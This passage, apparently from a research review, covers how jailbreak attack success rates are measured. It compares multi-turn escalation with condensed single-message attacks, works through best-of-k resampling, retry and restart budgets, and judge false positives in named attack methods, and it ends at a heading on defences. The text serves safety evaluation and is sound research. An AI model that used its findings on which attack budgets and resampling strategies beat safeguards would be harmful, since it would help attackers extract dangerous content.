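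The choice of conversations affects the result in both directions. All of them had originally succeeded, which should favour the multi-turn form. But their messages were written to follow particular replies, so the conversation can become disjointed when another model replies differently. A single message avoids this problem.

Spreading instructions over several turns can also make models perform worse, even on harmless tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites Laban and colleagues (2025), who found that performance on ordinary tasks drops by 39% on average. A model might fail to produce harmful material for the same reason, so condensing an attack into one message could help the attacker by making the instructions easier to follow.

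Much of the strength of these human-written attacks evidently comes from their content, since they keep it when the back-and-forth is removed. Structure also seems to matter, because the success rate against GPT-4o varied by almost 18 points between the three versions, which contain the same user messages. Condensing a conversation into a structured message removes the turns but also adds a demand about form, which links multi-turn escalation to format-lock. If the success rate stays the same, the two changes may have cancelled out. A harmful request that works after five turns may therefore owe part of its success to how the last turn asks for the answer.

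### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing evidence shows that conversation history can change how a model answers the same request, sometimes shifting the attack success rate by 30 points or more, and that the size of this effect varies greatly between models. Testing only single messages or only conversations will very likely miss some attacks that work in the other form. But nobody has shown that spreading the same content over several turns, with the same number of attempts, generally raises the success rate. When the content was nearly the same, the average difference was 3 points on models from 2024.

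A better experiment would start with one script of user messages for each harmful goal, written before anyone knows whether it works. The evaluator would send the script both as separate messages and as one joined message, each with and without a required output structure. A direct request for the same goal would be the baseline. The rates below are invented.

| Condition | Messages | Required structure | Success rate |
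|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1 | No | 5% |
| Full script | 1 | No | 20% |
| Full script | 5 | No | 28% |
| Full script | 1 | Yes | 30% |
| Full script | 5 | Yes | 34% |

In this example, the script's content adds 15 points to the direct request. Spreading the script over five turns adds 8 more, and requiring a structure adds 10. Doing both adds 14 points, not 18, so their effects overlap. An evaluator who tested only the direct request and the structured conversation would see a rise of 29 points and might attribute all of it to the conversation.

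Every condition needs the same number of complete runs, with no retries inside a run. The judge should read everything the target wrote, not just the last reply. If the two unstructured versions of the script gave different outcomes on 24% of the goals, detecting an 8-point difference with 80% probability would take about 290 goals per model, roughly six times as many as Gibbs and colleagues had.

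One more condition would separate the effect of splitting the text across turns from the effect of the model's own replies. The evaluator would send the script over several turns but replace the model's earlier replies with neutral filler, as *IHDec* (2026) did in a study of whether models keep to their system instructions. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that altering a model's earlier replies changed later outcomes even after controlling for the length of the history, so the filler should be about as long as the replies it replaces.

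Experiments that compare a continuous conversation with separate messages are practical. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) used a balanced design of 200 sessions to study how chat models describe themselves. Each session used the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous conversation or with a new conversation for each question. The design also varied the interviewer's role and warmth.

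A fixed script can't measure what an attacker gains from reading the replies. An evaluator could instead use an attacker model that sends the same number of messages in two conditions and remembers every reply in both. It would continue a single conversation in one condition and start a new conversation with each message in the other. Because the attacker could learn from the same number of replies either way, a higher success rate in the single conversation would come from the history that the target model sees.

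## How do extra attempts and turns change the success rate?

A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so an attacker who fails once can simply try again. Suppose an attack on a particular goal succeeds with probability *p* at each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

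P(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success (*p* = 0.02), the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 64% chance in fifty, even though the model is unchanged.

The assumption that attempts are independent fits best when the attacker sends the same message in a new conversation each time. It fits less well when the attacker retries within one conversation, because earlier refusals tend to lead to more refusals. It also fails when the attacker learns from each reply.

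### The spread across goals

A test covers many goals, and some are easier to reach than others. If goal *i* has success probability *p*ᵢ and there are *n* goals, the expected result is

best-of-*k* ASR = 1 − (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.

The average of the *p*ᵢ is the one-shot ASR, but it doesn't determine the best-of-*k* ASR. For example, suppose attacks on model A have a 2% chance of success on every goal, while attacks on model B always succeed on 2% of the goals and never succeed on the rest.

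| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |

These two models are the extremes. With independent attempts, a one-shot ASR of 2% is compatible with any best-of-50 ASR from 2% to 64%.

Extra attempts raise the success rate, but by less than they would if every script had the same chance of success. Song and colleagues ran each script in several multi-turn sets up to ten times. With LLaMA Guard as the judge, Red Queen's scripts had an attack success rate of 18.5% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with one trial and 62.8% with ten. Equal chances would have given about 87% with ten.

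The spread of success rates across conversations can also change which attack looks stronger. On GPT-4.1-mini, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the human-written MHJ conversations had a success rate of 70.1% with one trial, compared with 58.2% for Red Queen's templates. With ten trials, Red Queen was ahead, at 93.0% to 82.9%. MHJ apparently has more conversations that hardly ever work on this model, alongside many that usually do. With LLaMA Guard as the judge, MHJ stayed well ahead on the same model at every number of trials.

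A tester who saves every reply can calculate the best-of-*k* ASR for any *k* up to the number of attempts made. If a goal had *c* successes in *m* attempts, the chance that a random selection of *k* of those attempts includes a success is

1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. One success in 50 attempts, for example, gives 20% for *k* = 10. The tester then averages over the goals.

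Predicting the result of more attempts than the tester made is harder. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious method, which puts each goal's measured success rate *p* into 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ for *k* attempts, tends to give too low an answer. For example, a goal with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The method would then predict a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, even though the goal would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts about 86% of the time.

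Feng and colleagues instead assume that the *p*ᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *k*, this implies

share of goals not yet reached ≈ *C* ÷ *k*ᵅ,

where *C* and α depend on the attack, the target and the judge. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts would cut the share of unreached goals to about 40% of its previous value. A smaller α means that more goals have a success probability near zero, so the ASR rises more slowly. (The paper claims the reverse in one passage, but its own formula implies this.)

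The method was tested on 159 HarmBench goals with three attacks, two targets and two judges. It used 100 attempts per goal to predict the best-of-1,000 attack success rate, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. Each fitted curve applies only to the combination of attack, target, judge and goals that produced it. All three attacks were single-message, so the results don't cover multi-turn attacks.

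### Comparing the same quantity

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a defined quantity, just as a survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. To define the quantity, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population of goals the test goals represent, under what conditions the attacker works, and how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result. If two tests combine attempts differently, their ASRs estimate different quantities, and a larger sample doesn't make them comparable.

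A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat gave them different numbers of attempts. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, scored 89%. It sampled 8 replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per goal, and a scoring model picked the best one for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for text to add to the request, scored 31% with one reply per goal.

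An attack with a 1% chance of success per reply has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. The gap between the 89% and 31% success rates therefore can't show which attack is more effective per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Because GCG produced 500 candidate prompts during its search, they suggest allowing it 392 attempts too, for a fairer comparison.

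They then reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 to test the effect of the sampling settings, drawing 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. The one-shot ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. This made the model more like model A in the invented example, a change that has little effect on the success rate for a single attempt but a large effect over 49 attempts.

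### Resampling the plain request

If repetition alone can raise an ASR this much, part of an attack's reported success may come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this using 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, which had allowed about 50 attempts per goal. They sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and the ASR was 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. A single plain request had succeeded 31% of the time.

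The best jailbreak's success rate is 57 points higher than that of a single plain request, but only about 5 points higher than that of 50 plain requests. Evaluators who report a best-of-*k* ASR for an attack therefore need a baseline of the plain request resampled *k* times, because only the difference between the two rates can come from the attack's design.

The 83% is not a good measure of how dangerous the model is. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, for example, only one plainly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbids. The temperature of 2.0 is also far above ordinary settings. The unclear requests matter less for the comparison with the jailbreaks, which were tested on the same requests, but the two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is only approximate.

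In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. In their main test, with one reply per request, none of the 50 had succeeded. With 100 replies, 25 requests succeeded at least once according to a judge model, and all 50 did according to a rule that only looks for refusal phrases. Some replies were incoherent or off topic, and every extra reply is another chance for a judge to count a harmless one as a success by mistake. Even so, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, because a success probability of 0.7% per reply gives an even chance of at least one success in 100 replies.

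Llama 2 dates from 2023, and neither experiment shows how well plain resampling would work on a current model. Evaluators have to measure the resampling baseline again for each target, with the same temperature and judge as the attack.

A single-turn baseline should get as many replies from the target as the multi-turn attack it is compared with. For the five-turn attack in *AutoAdv*, an evaluator could send the single-turn version in five new conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) partly follows this approach. It allows each multi-turn method one attempt of up to five turns and adjusts the single-turn methods to query the target about as often. Attacks that send the same number of queries can still differ in effort because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, some also use extra models or long searches.

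### A controlled test of multi-turn budgets

Zhang and colleagues tested how limits on exchanges, retries and restarts affect multi-turn attacks. They ran five methods, all using Qwen-2.5-32B to write messages, on the same 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-8B. The generous setting followed each method's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per goal. The restricted setting allowed up to 10 exchanges, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts.

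| Method | GPT-5, up to 50 exchanges | GPT-5, up to 10 exchanges | Average change on the four targets, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | −20.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | −4.4 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | −23.3 |
| ActorBreaker (also called ActorAttack) | 35.2% | 15.1% | −29.3 |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | +0.8 |

The methods did not all use the same judge, so the table is better for comparing budgets than for ranking methods. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell 35 points with the smaller budget, and ActorBreaker and X-Teaming had over 40% fewer successes. Crescendo's change from 24.1% to 24.8% is one extra goal out of 159. Its 5-point gain on GPT-4o with the smaller budget is probably chance, since each rate has a 95% margin of error of about 6 or 7 points.

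Both settings capped conversations at five turns, so the experiment did not test longer conversations. The larger budget allowed retries and fresh starts. ActorBreaker could try five plans for each goal instead of one, and X-Teaming could try ten.

Crescendo had no fresh starts in either setting. Its larger budget raised the retries per turn from three to ten, which helps only if the target refuses the first four versions of a message and then accepts a later one. Its stable result therefore shows that extra retries within a turn add little, but fresh starts could still help.

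Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggests that full reruns do help. They combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising them and steering the conversation, then ran the combined attack up to 15 times per goal. Its success rate rose quickly over the first few runs. X-Teaming's success rate rose more slowly and ended at a similar level, although it used a different planned strategy in each run. Random variation in the messages was enough to produce usefully different conversations, much as resampling does for replies.

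#### What explained the remaining differences

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an attack mattered most when budgets were equal. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another method, keeping the best version after each stage. They replaced the part that writes messages first, then the part that revises failed messages, then the part that decides whether to continue or retry. The target was GPT-4o, with up to five turns and 20 exchanges.

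Replacing Crescendo's message writer lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the other two parts had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming had the stronger writers, and both write each message after reading the target's previous reply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why they were stronger, but the writers also differ in other ways.

This is good evidence that the writing matters a great deal, but it comes from only one target and one starting point. The parts might have ranked differently with another starting method or order of swaps. The researchers also simplified several parts to make them interchangeable. For example, they removed Chain of Attack's rule of retrying until it succeeds or runs out of budget, which may have been one of the method's main strengths.

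### Retries, restarts and stopping rules

Two tests can allow the same number of messages and still give the attacker very different chances of success. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs five turns, and the target has a 60% chance of answering at each one. Assume the attacker can delete refusals and the chances are independent.

- With no second chances, the attack succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% of the time.
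- With up to three retries at each turn, it succeeds (1 − 0.4⁴)⁵ ≈ 88% of the time.
- If the attacker must start again from the first turn after every refusal, with up to 20 messages in total, it succeeds about 48% of the time.

The last two attackers both send at most 20 messages, but only the one that retries individual turns keeps its earlier progress after a failure. This difference disappears for attacks that work in one message, since they have no progress to lose. In practice, restarting may have an advantage that this example leaves out, because a new plan can succeed where the old one was bound to fail.

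Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B reversed when they changed both the number and the arrangement of attempts. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request initially beat one based on a fictional scenario by 32 points. After they cut the rewording attack from five separate searches of up to five rounds each to one such search, and gave the fictional scenario five replies instead of one, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. Both attacks had at most five candidate replies in the second comparison, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of replies from the effect of losing the separate searches.

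#### Any harmful turn or only the last

A multi-turn test also needs a rule for which replies count. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, report results under two rules. The last-turn rule counts only the final reply, while the any-turn rule counts a goal as reached if any reply in the first ten turns succeeds. If a target gives harmful instructions at turn 3 but refuses in its final reply at turn 5, the attack fails under the last-turn rule and succeeds under the any-turn rule.

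The any-turn rule suits a test of whether harmful material ever appeared. But when every turn is a full attempt at the goal, the rule is close to best-of-*k* scoring, even if the report describes the whole conversation as one attempt.

If an attacker stops as soon as a judge accepts a reply, that reply becomes the last one, so the attack's last-turn and any-turn scores from that judge are equal. A scripted attack that always runs to its final message can succeed earlier and fail on the last turn, so its two scores can differ. *SEMA-Auto* warns that judge models can give different verdicts on the same reply, which makes an attacker that stops at the first accepted reply more likely to stop on a false success.

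Stopping at the first success also saves money. With *p* = 0.02 and a limit of 50 independent attempts, a tester who does this makes about 32 attempts per goal on average. But the tester then knows only when the first success came, and the formula for other values of *k* requires the full count of successes in a fixed number of attempts.

Turn-by-turn figures also need careful interpretation. In *PsychJail* (2026), the typical successful attack succeeded on its first turn, so averages over five-turn conversations mostly describe what happened after the success. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) measures success on related follow-up questions only for goals where the first turn succeeded. As in a test with prepared replies, the result is a conditional rate, which is higher than the share of all goals that succeed on both the first turn and the follow-up.

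### Which budget suits which threat

The right budget depends on who might cause the harm and how. For harm in ordinary use, where many people each ask once, the one-shot ASR is the natural measure. If a million people each make a request that succeeds 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 of them will get a harmful reply. Models A and B in the invented example are equally risky here because only the average matters.

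A determined person at a chat window can reword requests and open new conversations, but usually has limited patience and can't delete refusals. A different test would suit this case, with adaptive messages, a few restarts, a realistic turn limit and no backtracking.

An attacker who automates requests through the model's API can make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one goal. Best-of-*k* ASR with a large *k* is the relevant measure here, particularly for information that does lasting damage once anyone has it. Model A is much less safe than model B against this attacker.

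Best-of-*k* scoring assumes that the attacker can tell which reply succeeded. That is easy if the goal is an insulting poem and hard if it is a technical procedure the attacker doesn't understand. A second model can help the attacker choose. When Chouldechova and colleagues let a separate scoring model pick the reply, instead of the judge that decided success, the attack success rate fell only modestly. But the scoring model and the judge had similar training, so an attacker with a less suitable scorer might do worse.

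The provider may also cut the attacker off. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads the provider to block the attacker with probability *d*. The chance of success before a block is

*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding (*p* = 0.02) and a 5% chance of getting the account blocked (*d* = 0.05), the attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is at most about 29%, however many attempts they plan to make. A best-of-1,000 result would greatly overstate this attacker's chances. It would be the better guide for a model with public weights, because an attacker can run that model privately, where nobody can block them.

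## How does the judge change the success rate?

Every attack success rate depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes in both directions. The true-positive rate, or TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts. The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of all other replies that it counts by mistake. If *a* is the true success rate with one reply per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

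expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its ASR equals *a* on average. Any other judge misses some real successes and counts some failures as successes, and these errors cancel out only by chance.

The formula requires a definition of success that is separate from the judge, such as an expert's reading of the provider's usage policy. Many studies lack a written one. Without it, researchers have nothing to compare the judge's verdicts with, so they can't measure its accuracy.

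### Equal accuracy, different errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports an average rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that, for every 100 replies from the first system, the judge marks on average 12 successes as failures and 8 failures as successes. For the second system, it marks 5 successes as failures and 15 failures as successes.

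| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes the judge counts | 38 | 45 |
| Other replies the judge counts | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Measured ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge is stricter with system A than with system B. It misses more of the successful attacks on system A but wrongly counts fewer failed ones as successes, so its overall accuracy is 80% for both systems. A report that gave only this accuracy would make system B look less safe, and a larger test would make that wrong result more precise without correcting it.

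False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If two models have true rates of 1% and 10%, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% gives expected ASRs of 5.9% and 13.5%, so a tenfold difference in true rates appears as about a twofold one. For the safer model, about 85% of the counted successes are false positives.

Judges seem to treat models differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, an attack's success rate under a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tested Anthropic's Claude models. In one jailbreak scenario,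 the Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 once OpenAI had allowed for errors by the automatic grader.

A judge's errors can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add garbled text to a request, which may make the target more likely to produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for compliance. Other judges undercount successful attacks. A judge that searched for set phrases gave one attack a success rate of 0% on every model, while another judge gave it up to 43% on GPT models.

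The length of a reply may also affect the judge's verdict. HarmBench reports that the attack success rate fell as target models generated more text. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since a harmful answer doesn't usually become harmless when the model writes more.

The formula above applies to a single reply per goal, but false positives accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If none of the replies is harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, a judge with an FPR of 5% has a 40% chance of counting at least one of ten replies as a success, and a 92% chance with fifty. Judges probably repeat the same mistake on similar replies, so the chance grows more slowly in practice. Even so, a judge that is accurate enough for a one-shot test can still produce far too many false successes in a best-of-50 test.

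### Three judges, five attacks

Zhang and colleagues checked how much the judge mattered for the five multi-turn attacks in their budget experiment. They adapted three judges from the original attacks. The judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door give a yes-or-no verdict. The third, shared by ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, scores harmfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues also used it for Crescendo. They scored each attack with its own judge, then recounted, accepting a success only if all three judges agreed. The table shows the results on GPT-4o, with the smaller budget in the last column.

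| Method | Own judge, up to 50 exchanges | All three judges, up to 50 exchanges | All three judges, up to 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranks fourth with the original settings and first when both the judges and the budget are controlled. Foot-in-the-Door drops from third to last under the same controls. Its 69-point fall came entirely with the change of judges, while ActorBreaker lost about as much from the smaller budget as from the stricter count.

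The order changed even more on GPT-5. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door had led on that model, but fell to 11.3% and 7.6% with both controls. X-Teaming led with 25.2%, and Crescendo rose from last place to second with 18.3%. On both Llama-3 models, Crescendo came first and X-Teaming second.

The judges' instructions explain some of the disagreement. Chain of Attack's judge is supposed to count only replies that fully break the rules and answer the task comprehensively. However, one example in its instructions counts as a success a reply that opens with a refusal and then offers something related. A model that learns from this example will accept partial answers that the definition excludes. The five-point scale has separate scores for a reply with some prohibited content and one that does everything the user asked.

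The two yes-or-no judges gave similar success rates on most attacks, but on the Foot-in-the-Door attack, Foot-in-the-Door's own judge reported more than twice the rate that Chain of Attack's judge did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge built for one attack may overfit to it.

Another possible reason is that some attacks stop when their own judge accepts a reply, and the judge is sometimes wrong. A second judge that makes different mistakes will reject some of these wrongly accepted replies, even if it is no better overall. The cross-check is therefore somewhat unfair to attacks with lenient judges. Foot-in-the-Door might have succeeded more often if a stricter judge had made it continue.

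The unanimous count isn't the true success rate either. If each judge catches 90% of real successes and their misses are independent, all three will agree on only 73% of them (0.9³). But all three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they probably share some mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate judges. GPT-4o was also one of the targets, so it judged its own replies. The experiment is convincing evidence that the ranking changes easily, but weaker evidence of which attack is strongest.

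### Partial help and late refusals

The instructions for these three judges include only the goal and one reply, so the judges are poorly suited to judging help that a model spreads over several turns. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model may also meet part of the harmful goal without any obvious violation.

Suppose the model explains why five of the six suspects in the detective novel could not have done it, then refuses at the last turn to name the murderer. A judge that reads only the last reply sees a clear refusal, but one that reads the whole conversation can see that the tester has learned the name by elimination.

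Judging the whole conversation introduces other errors. A careless judge may blame the model for material the attacker supplied. Some of what the model contributed may be ordinary facts it would give anyone. The judge also needs a rule for how much partial help counts as a success, which a "harmfulness" score leaves vague.

A checklist would make the rule explicit. Before the test, the evaluator lists the pieces of information the goal requires, and the judge marks each piece the model supplied in any reply. If the goal needs four pieces and the model gives three before refusing, the evaluator records three out of four, instead of a failure under one rule and a success under another. The evaluator still has to choose a threshold for success, but readers can see it and apply a different one. The pieces may also differ in importance. For example, the missing piece could be the only hard part.

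Failure-First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong* describes Crescendo-style tests on DeepSeek-R1 in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters served as the judge. On 20 replies whose correct labels were known, the judge got 3 right, while random guessing among the five categories would have got about 4. It mislabelled five harmless exchanges, four clear refusals and five incoherent replies as partial compliance.

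The project then regraded 20 of the attack conversations, 14 by hand and 6 with another small model. Full compliance rose from 30% to 65%, while full or partial compliance fell from 100% to 85%. The faulty judge had graded both real successes and real failures as partial compliance, which made the model look safer on the strict measure and less safe on the broad one. The corrected figures are also rough, since the 95% interval for 13 out of 20 is about 43% to 82%.

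### A valid record may contain nothing harmful

A program can check without error whether an output has the required structure, but the fields may still hold placeholder text, wrong information or a refusal.

In Failure-First's tests of models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, a structural check counted 96–100% of the replies as successes, while a model grader counted 43–63%. In the three runs with both measures, the difference was 37 to 50 percentage points. The grader, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, was a small model and was also one of the models under test. The lower figures are therefore uncertain too, but they are much closer to what a safety test should measure.

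A study of ordinary restaurant orders shows the same gap with a much better answer key. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave four models 300 orders to turn into structured records, with a small menu and one correct record for each order. Li ran the orders once with the format only requested in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. With enforcement, every record from every model matched the schema:

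| Model | Schema-valid | Correct record | Accepted an order it should have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

The last column counts orders that conflicted with an allergy or diet, or asked for something the restaurant didn't sell. All of these mistakes came from five of the ten order categories, so Gemma wrongly accepted about 83% of the orders in those five. Enforcement made Llama's records valid far more often, up from 68.7%, but its rate of correct records rose by only 4.3 points, which could be chance.

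Li's scoring is strict. A record that left out a default drink or portion size would count as wrong, so a 2% score doesn't mean the other 98% were useless. The test also had no attacker. But the result makes it hard to defend a safety test that treats valid JSON as proof of anything beyond correct formatting. A small model that can't fill in a lunch order correctly may also fill in a harmful record with nonsense.

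#### Refusals inside the format

A keyword rule can count a refusal as a successful attack when the refusal is written in the requested format. Failure-First's *We Were Wrong* describes a test of 120 replies from three models, with and without added safety instructions. A keyword rule gave format-lock attacks a 100% success rate in every condition. When the project regraded the replies with a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate stayed at 100% without safety instructions but fell to zero with two of the three sets of instructions. The models had written valid JSON with a refusal in the field for an action.

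Failure-First reports that the success rate dropped to 0 of 3 in each of those two conditions after regrading. This shows that a model can decline inside a required format, but three replies per condition are too few to estimate how often models do.

Across all the attacks in that test, the keyword rule's error also depended on whether the model had safety instructions. The rule overstated the success rate by about 17 percentage points without them and by 23 to 37 points with them. Models with instructions often discussed the request at length before declining, which the rule counted as compliance. For Nemotron 30B, the success rate was 80% under the keyword rule and 10% under Haiku. An error like this can hide most of the benefit of a defence, and Failure-First withdrew three of its claims as a result, including one that format-lock attacks resist every defence.

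Failure-First found the same weakness across its other tests when it regraded a larger set of replies. Of 1,840 replies that the keyword rule had marked as successes, Haiku graded 370 as full or partial compliance, which is 20% of the total and about 25% of those it could grade. Many of the rest were helpful answers to harmless questions.

The confirmation rate ranged from 9.2% for DeepSeek-R1 1.5B to 61.5% for SmolLM2 1.7B. If the keyword rule gave both models an ASR of 60% and missed no real successes, their confirmed rates would be about 6% and 37%, a more than sixfold difference. Haiku also makes mistakes, but they would have to be extremely large for the keyword rule to be reliable.

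#### What an option letter means

Forced choices create a different problem, because a reply of "B" contains almost no content. The attacker wrote all the options, and a choice among four carries at most two bits of information. The letter can still be useful if the question has one correct answer that the attacker doesn't know. If every option is harmful and none is clearly best, the letter mainly shows that the model did not refuse.

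The stricter measure in the forced-choice study by Chen and colleagues, which requires usable detail, is the better guide to harm. A rate based on the answer letters a model chooses may still be useful for measuring willingness, but it isn't comparable with a rate for written answers. The LessWrong post *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding* reports that safety scores shifted by 5 to 20 points when the answer format changed, on tests that weren't jailbreaks.

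### Working back to the true rate

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, they can turn the formula round and estimate the true success rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

For system B in the earlier example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, which is correct.

Failure-First's results for larger models show how much the correction could matter. The project reported a format-lock success rate of 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 7 of 23 replies. It used the same small DeepSeek grader as in its tests of tiny models, and Failure-First acknowledges that this grader had a false-positive rate of 30.8% on harmless material. If that rate carried over to Claude's replies, the grader would count about 7 of 23 as successes even if Claude had refused every time:

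23 × 0.308 ≈ 7.1.

The corrected estimate is therefore effectively zero (slightly negative), whatever the true-positive rate. For GPT-5.2 (reported rate 47.4%), the estimate is 28% if the grader caught 90% of real successes. But with only 19 replies, a grader with this false-positive rate would count nine or more successes about 10% of the time even if there were none. For Gemini 3 Flash (reported rate 23.8%), the estimate is −12%, an impossible rate. Chance could explain that, since the five successes counted in 21 replies are not far below the 6.5 expected from false positives alone. The assumed false-positive rate could also be wrong for these replies.

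The 30.8% false-positive rate may well not apply to format-lock attacks, because it comes from harmless material. A model normally gives a helpful answer there, and a weak grader could easily mistake that for harmful compliance. A failed format-lock attack more often produces a refusal or an empty-looking record. A plain refusal should be easier to recognise, so the real false-positive rate would be lower and some of Claude's seven successes would still count. Claude's baseline rates of 4% and 11% on other adversarial prompts also suggest a lower rate, since a grader that wrongly flagged 31% of refusals could hardly have produced them. However, the project used several graders over time, so the baseline rates are only weak evidence.

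The rate could also be higher on structured replies. The grader returned no usable verdict on 27–37% of the format-lock replies, which suggests that they were unusually hard to grade. The published 30.4% is therefore not enough to establish that any attack succeeded, though the calculation doesn't show that Claude resisted every attack.

Failure-First used Claude Haiku 4.5 for later grading, including the two regrading exercises. Success rates were lower under Haiku than under the earlier small graders. Full compliance was 18.8% of the replies Haiku could classify, compared with 25.0% before. The project attributes this mostly to better grading, but the two figures cover largely different replies, so differences between the replies may explain part of the drop. The project says its format-lock replies also need regrading by a frontier model. Only 75 of them come from the three large models,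 so a person could read those in an afternoon or two.

#### How many replies people need to check

Using the correction properly requires a sample of hand-labelled replies, and a small sample gives imprecise estimates of the judge's error rates. If a judge wrongly counts 5 of 20 harmless replies as successful attacks, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate runs from 9% to 49%. With 25 of 100, it runs from 17% to 35%.

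The correction also magnifies uncertainty in the ASR, because it divides by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a margin of error of 7 points becomes about 12 points, before adding the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR themselves. When TPR and FPR are close together, the judge barely distinguishes successes from failures, and no correction will recover the true rate.

After its grading mistakes, Failure-First began requiring that graders be tested on at least 20 labelled replies and rejecting any with accuracy below 70%. This test would have caught the grader that got 3 out of 20 right, but it would not catch much subtler errors, since a score of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy from 46% to 88%. It also relies on overall accuracy, and in an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge with 80% accuracy on both systems still created a false difference of 14 points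 between them.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and attack, where appropriate. With four targets, five attacks and 100 labelled replies for each combination, that means reading 2,000 replies. An evaluator who can't label that many could start with the replies used in the comparisons that the report's conclusions depend on, and label them without knowing which model or attack produced them.

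## Which defences lower the success rate, and how do current models fare?

The evidence that defences work is strongest for forced choices, where simple changes stopped most harmful answers in most of the models tested. The evidence is weaker for defences against escalation. Detectors that did well on one kind of conversation did badly on another, and the published tests mostly used attackers who did not adapt to the detectors.

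### A gradient detector reads the history

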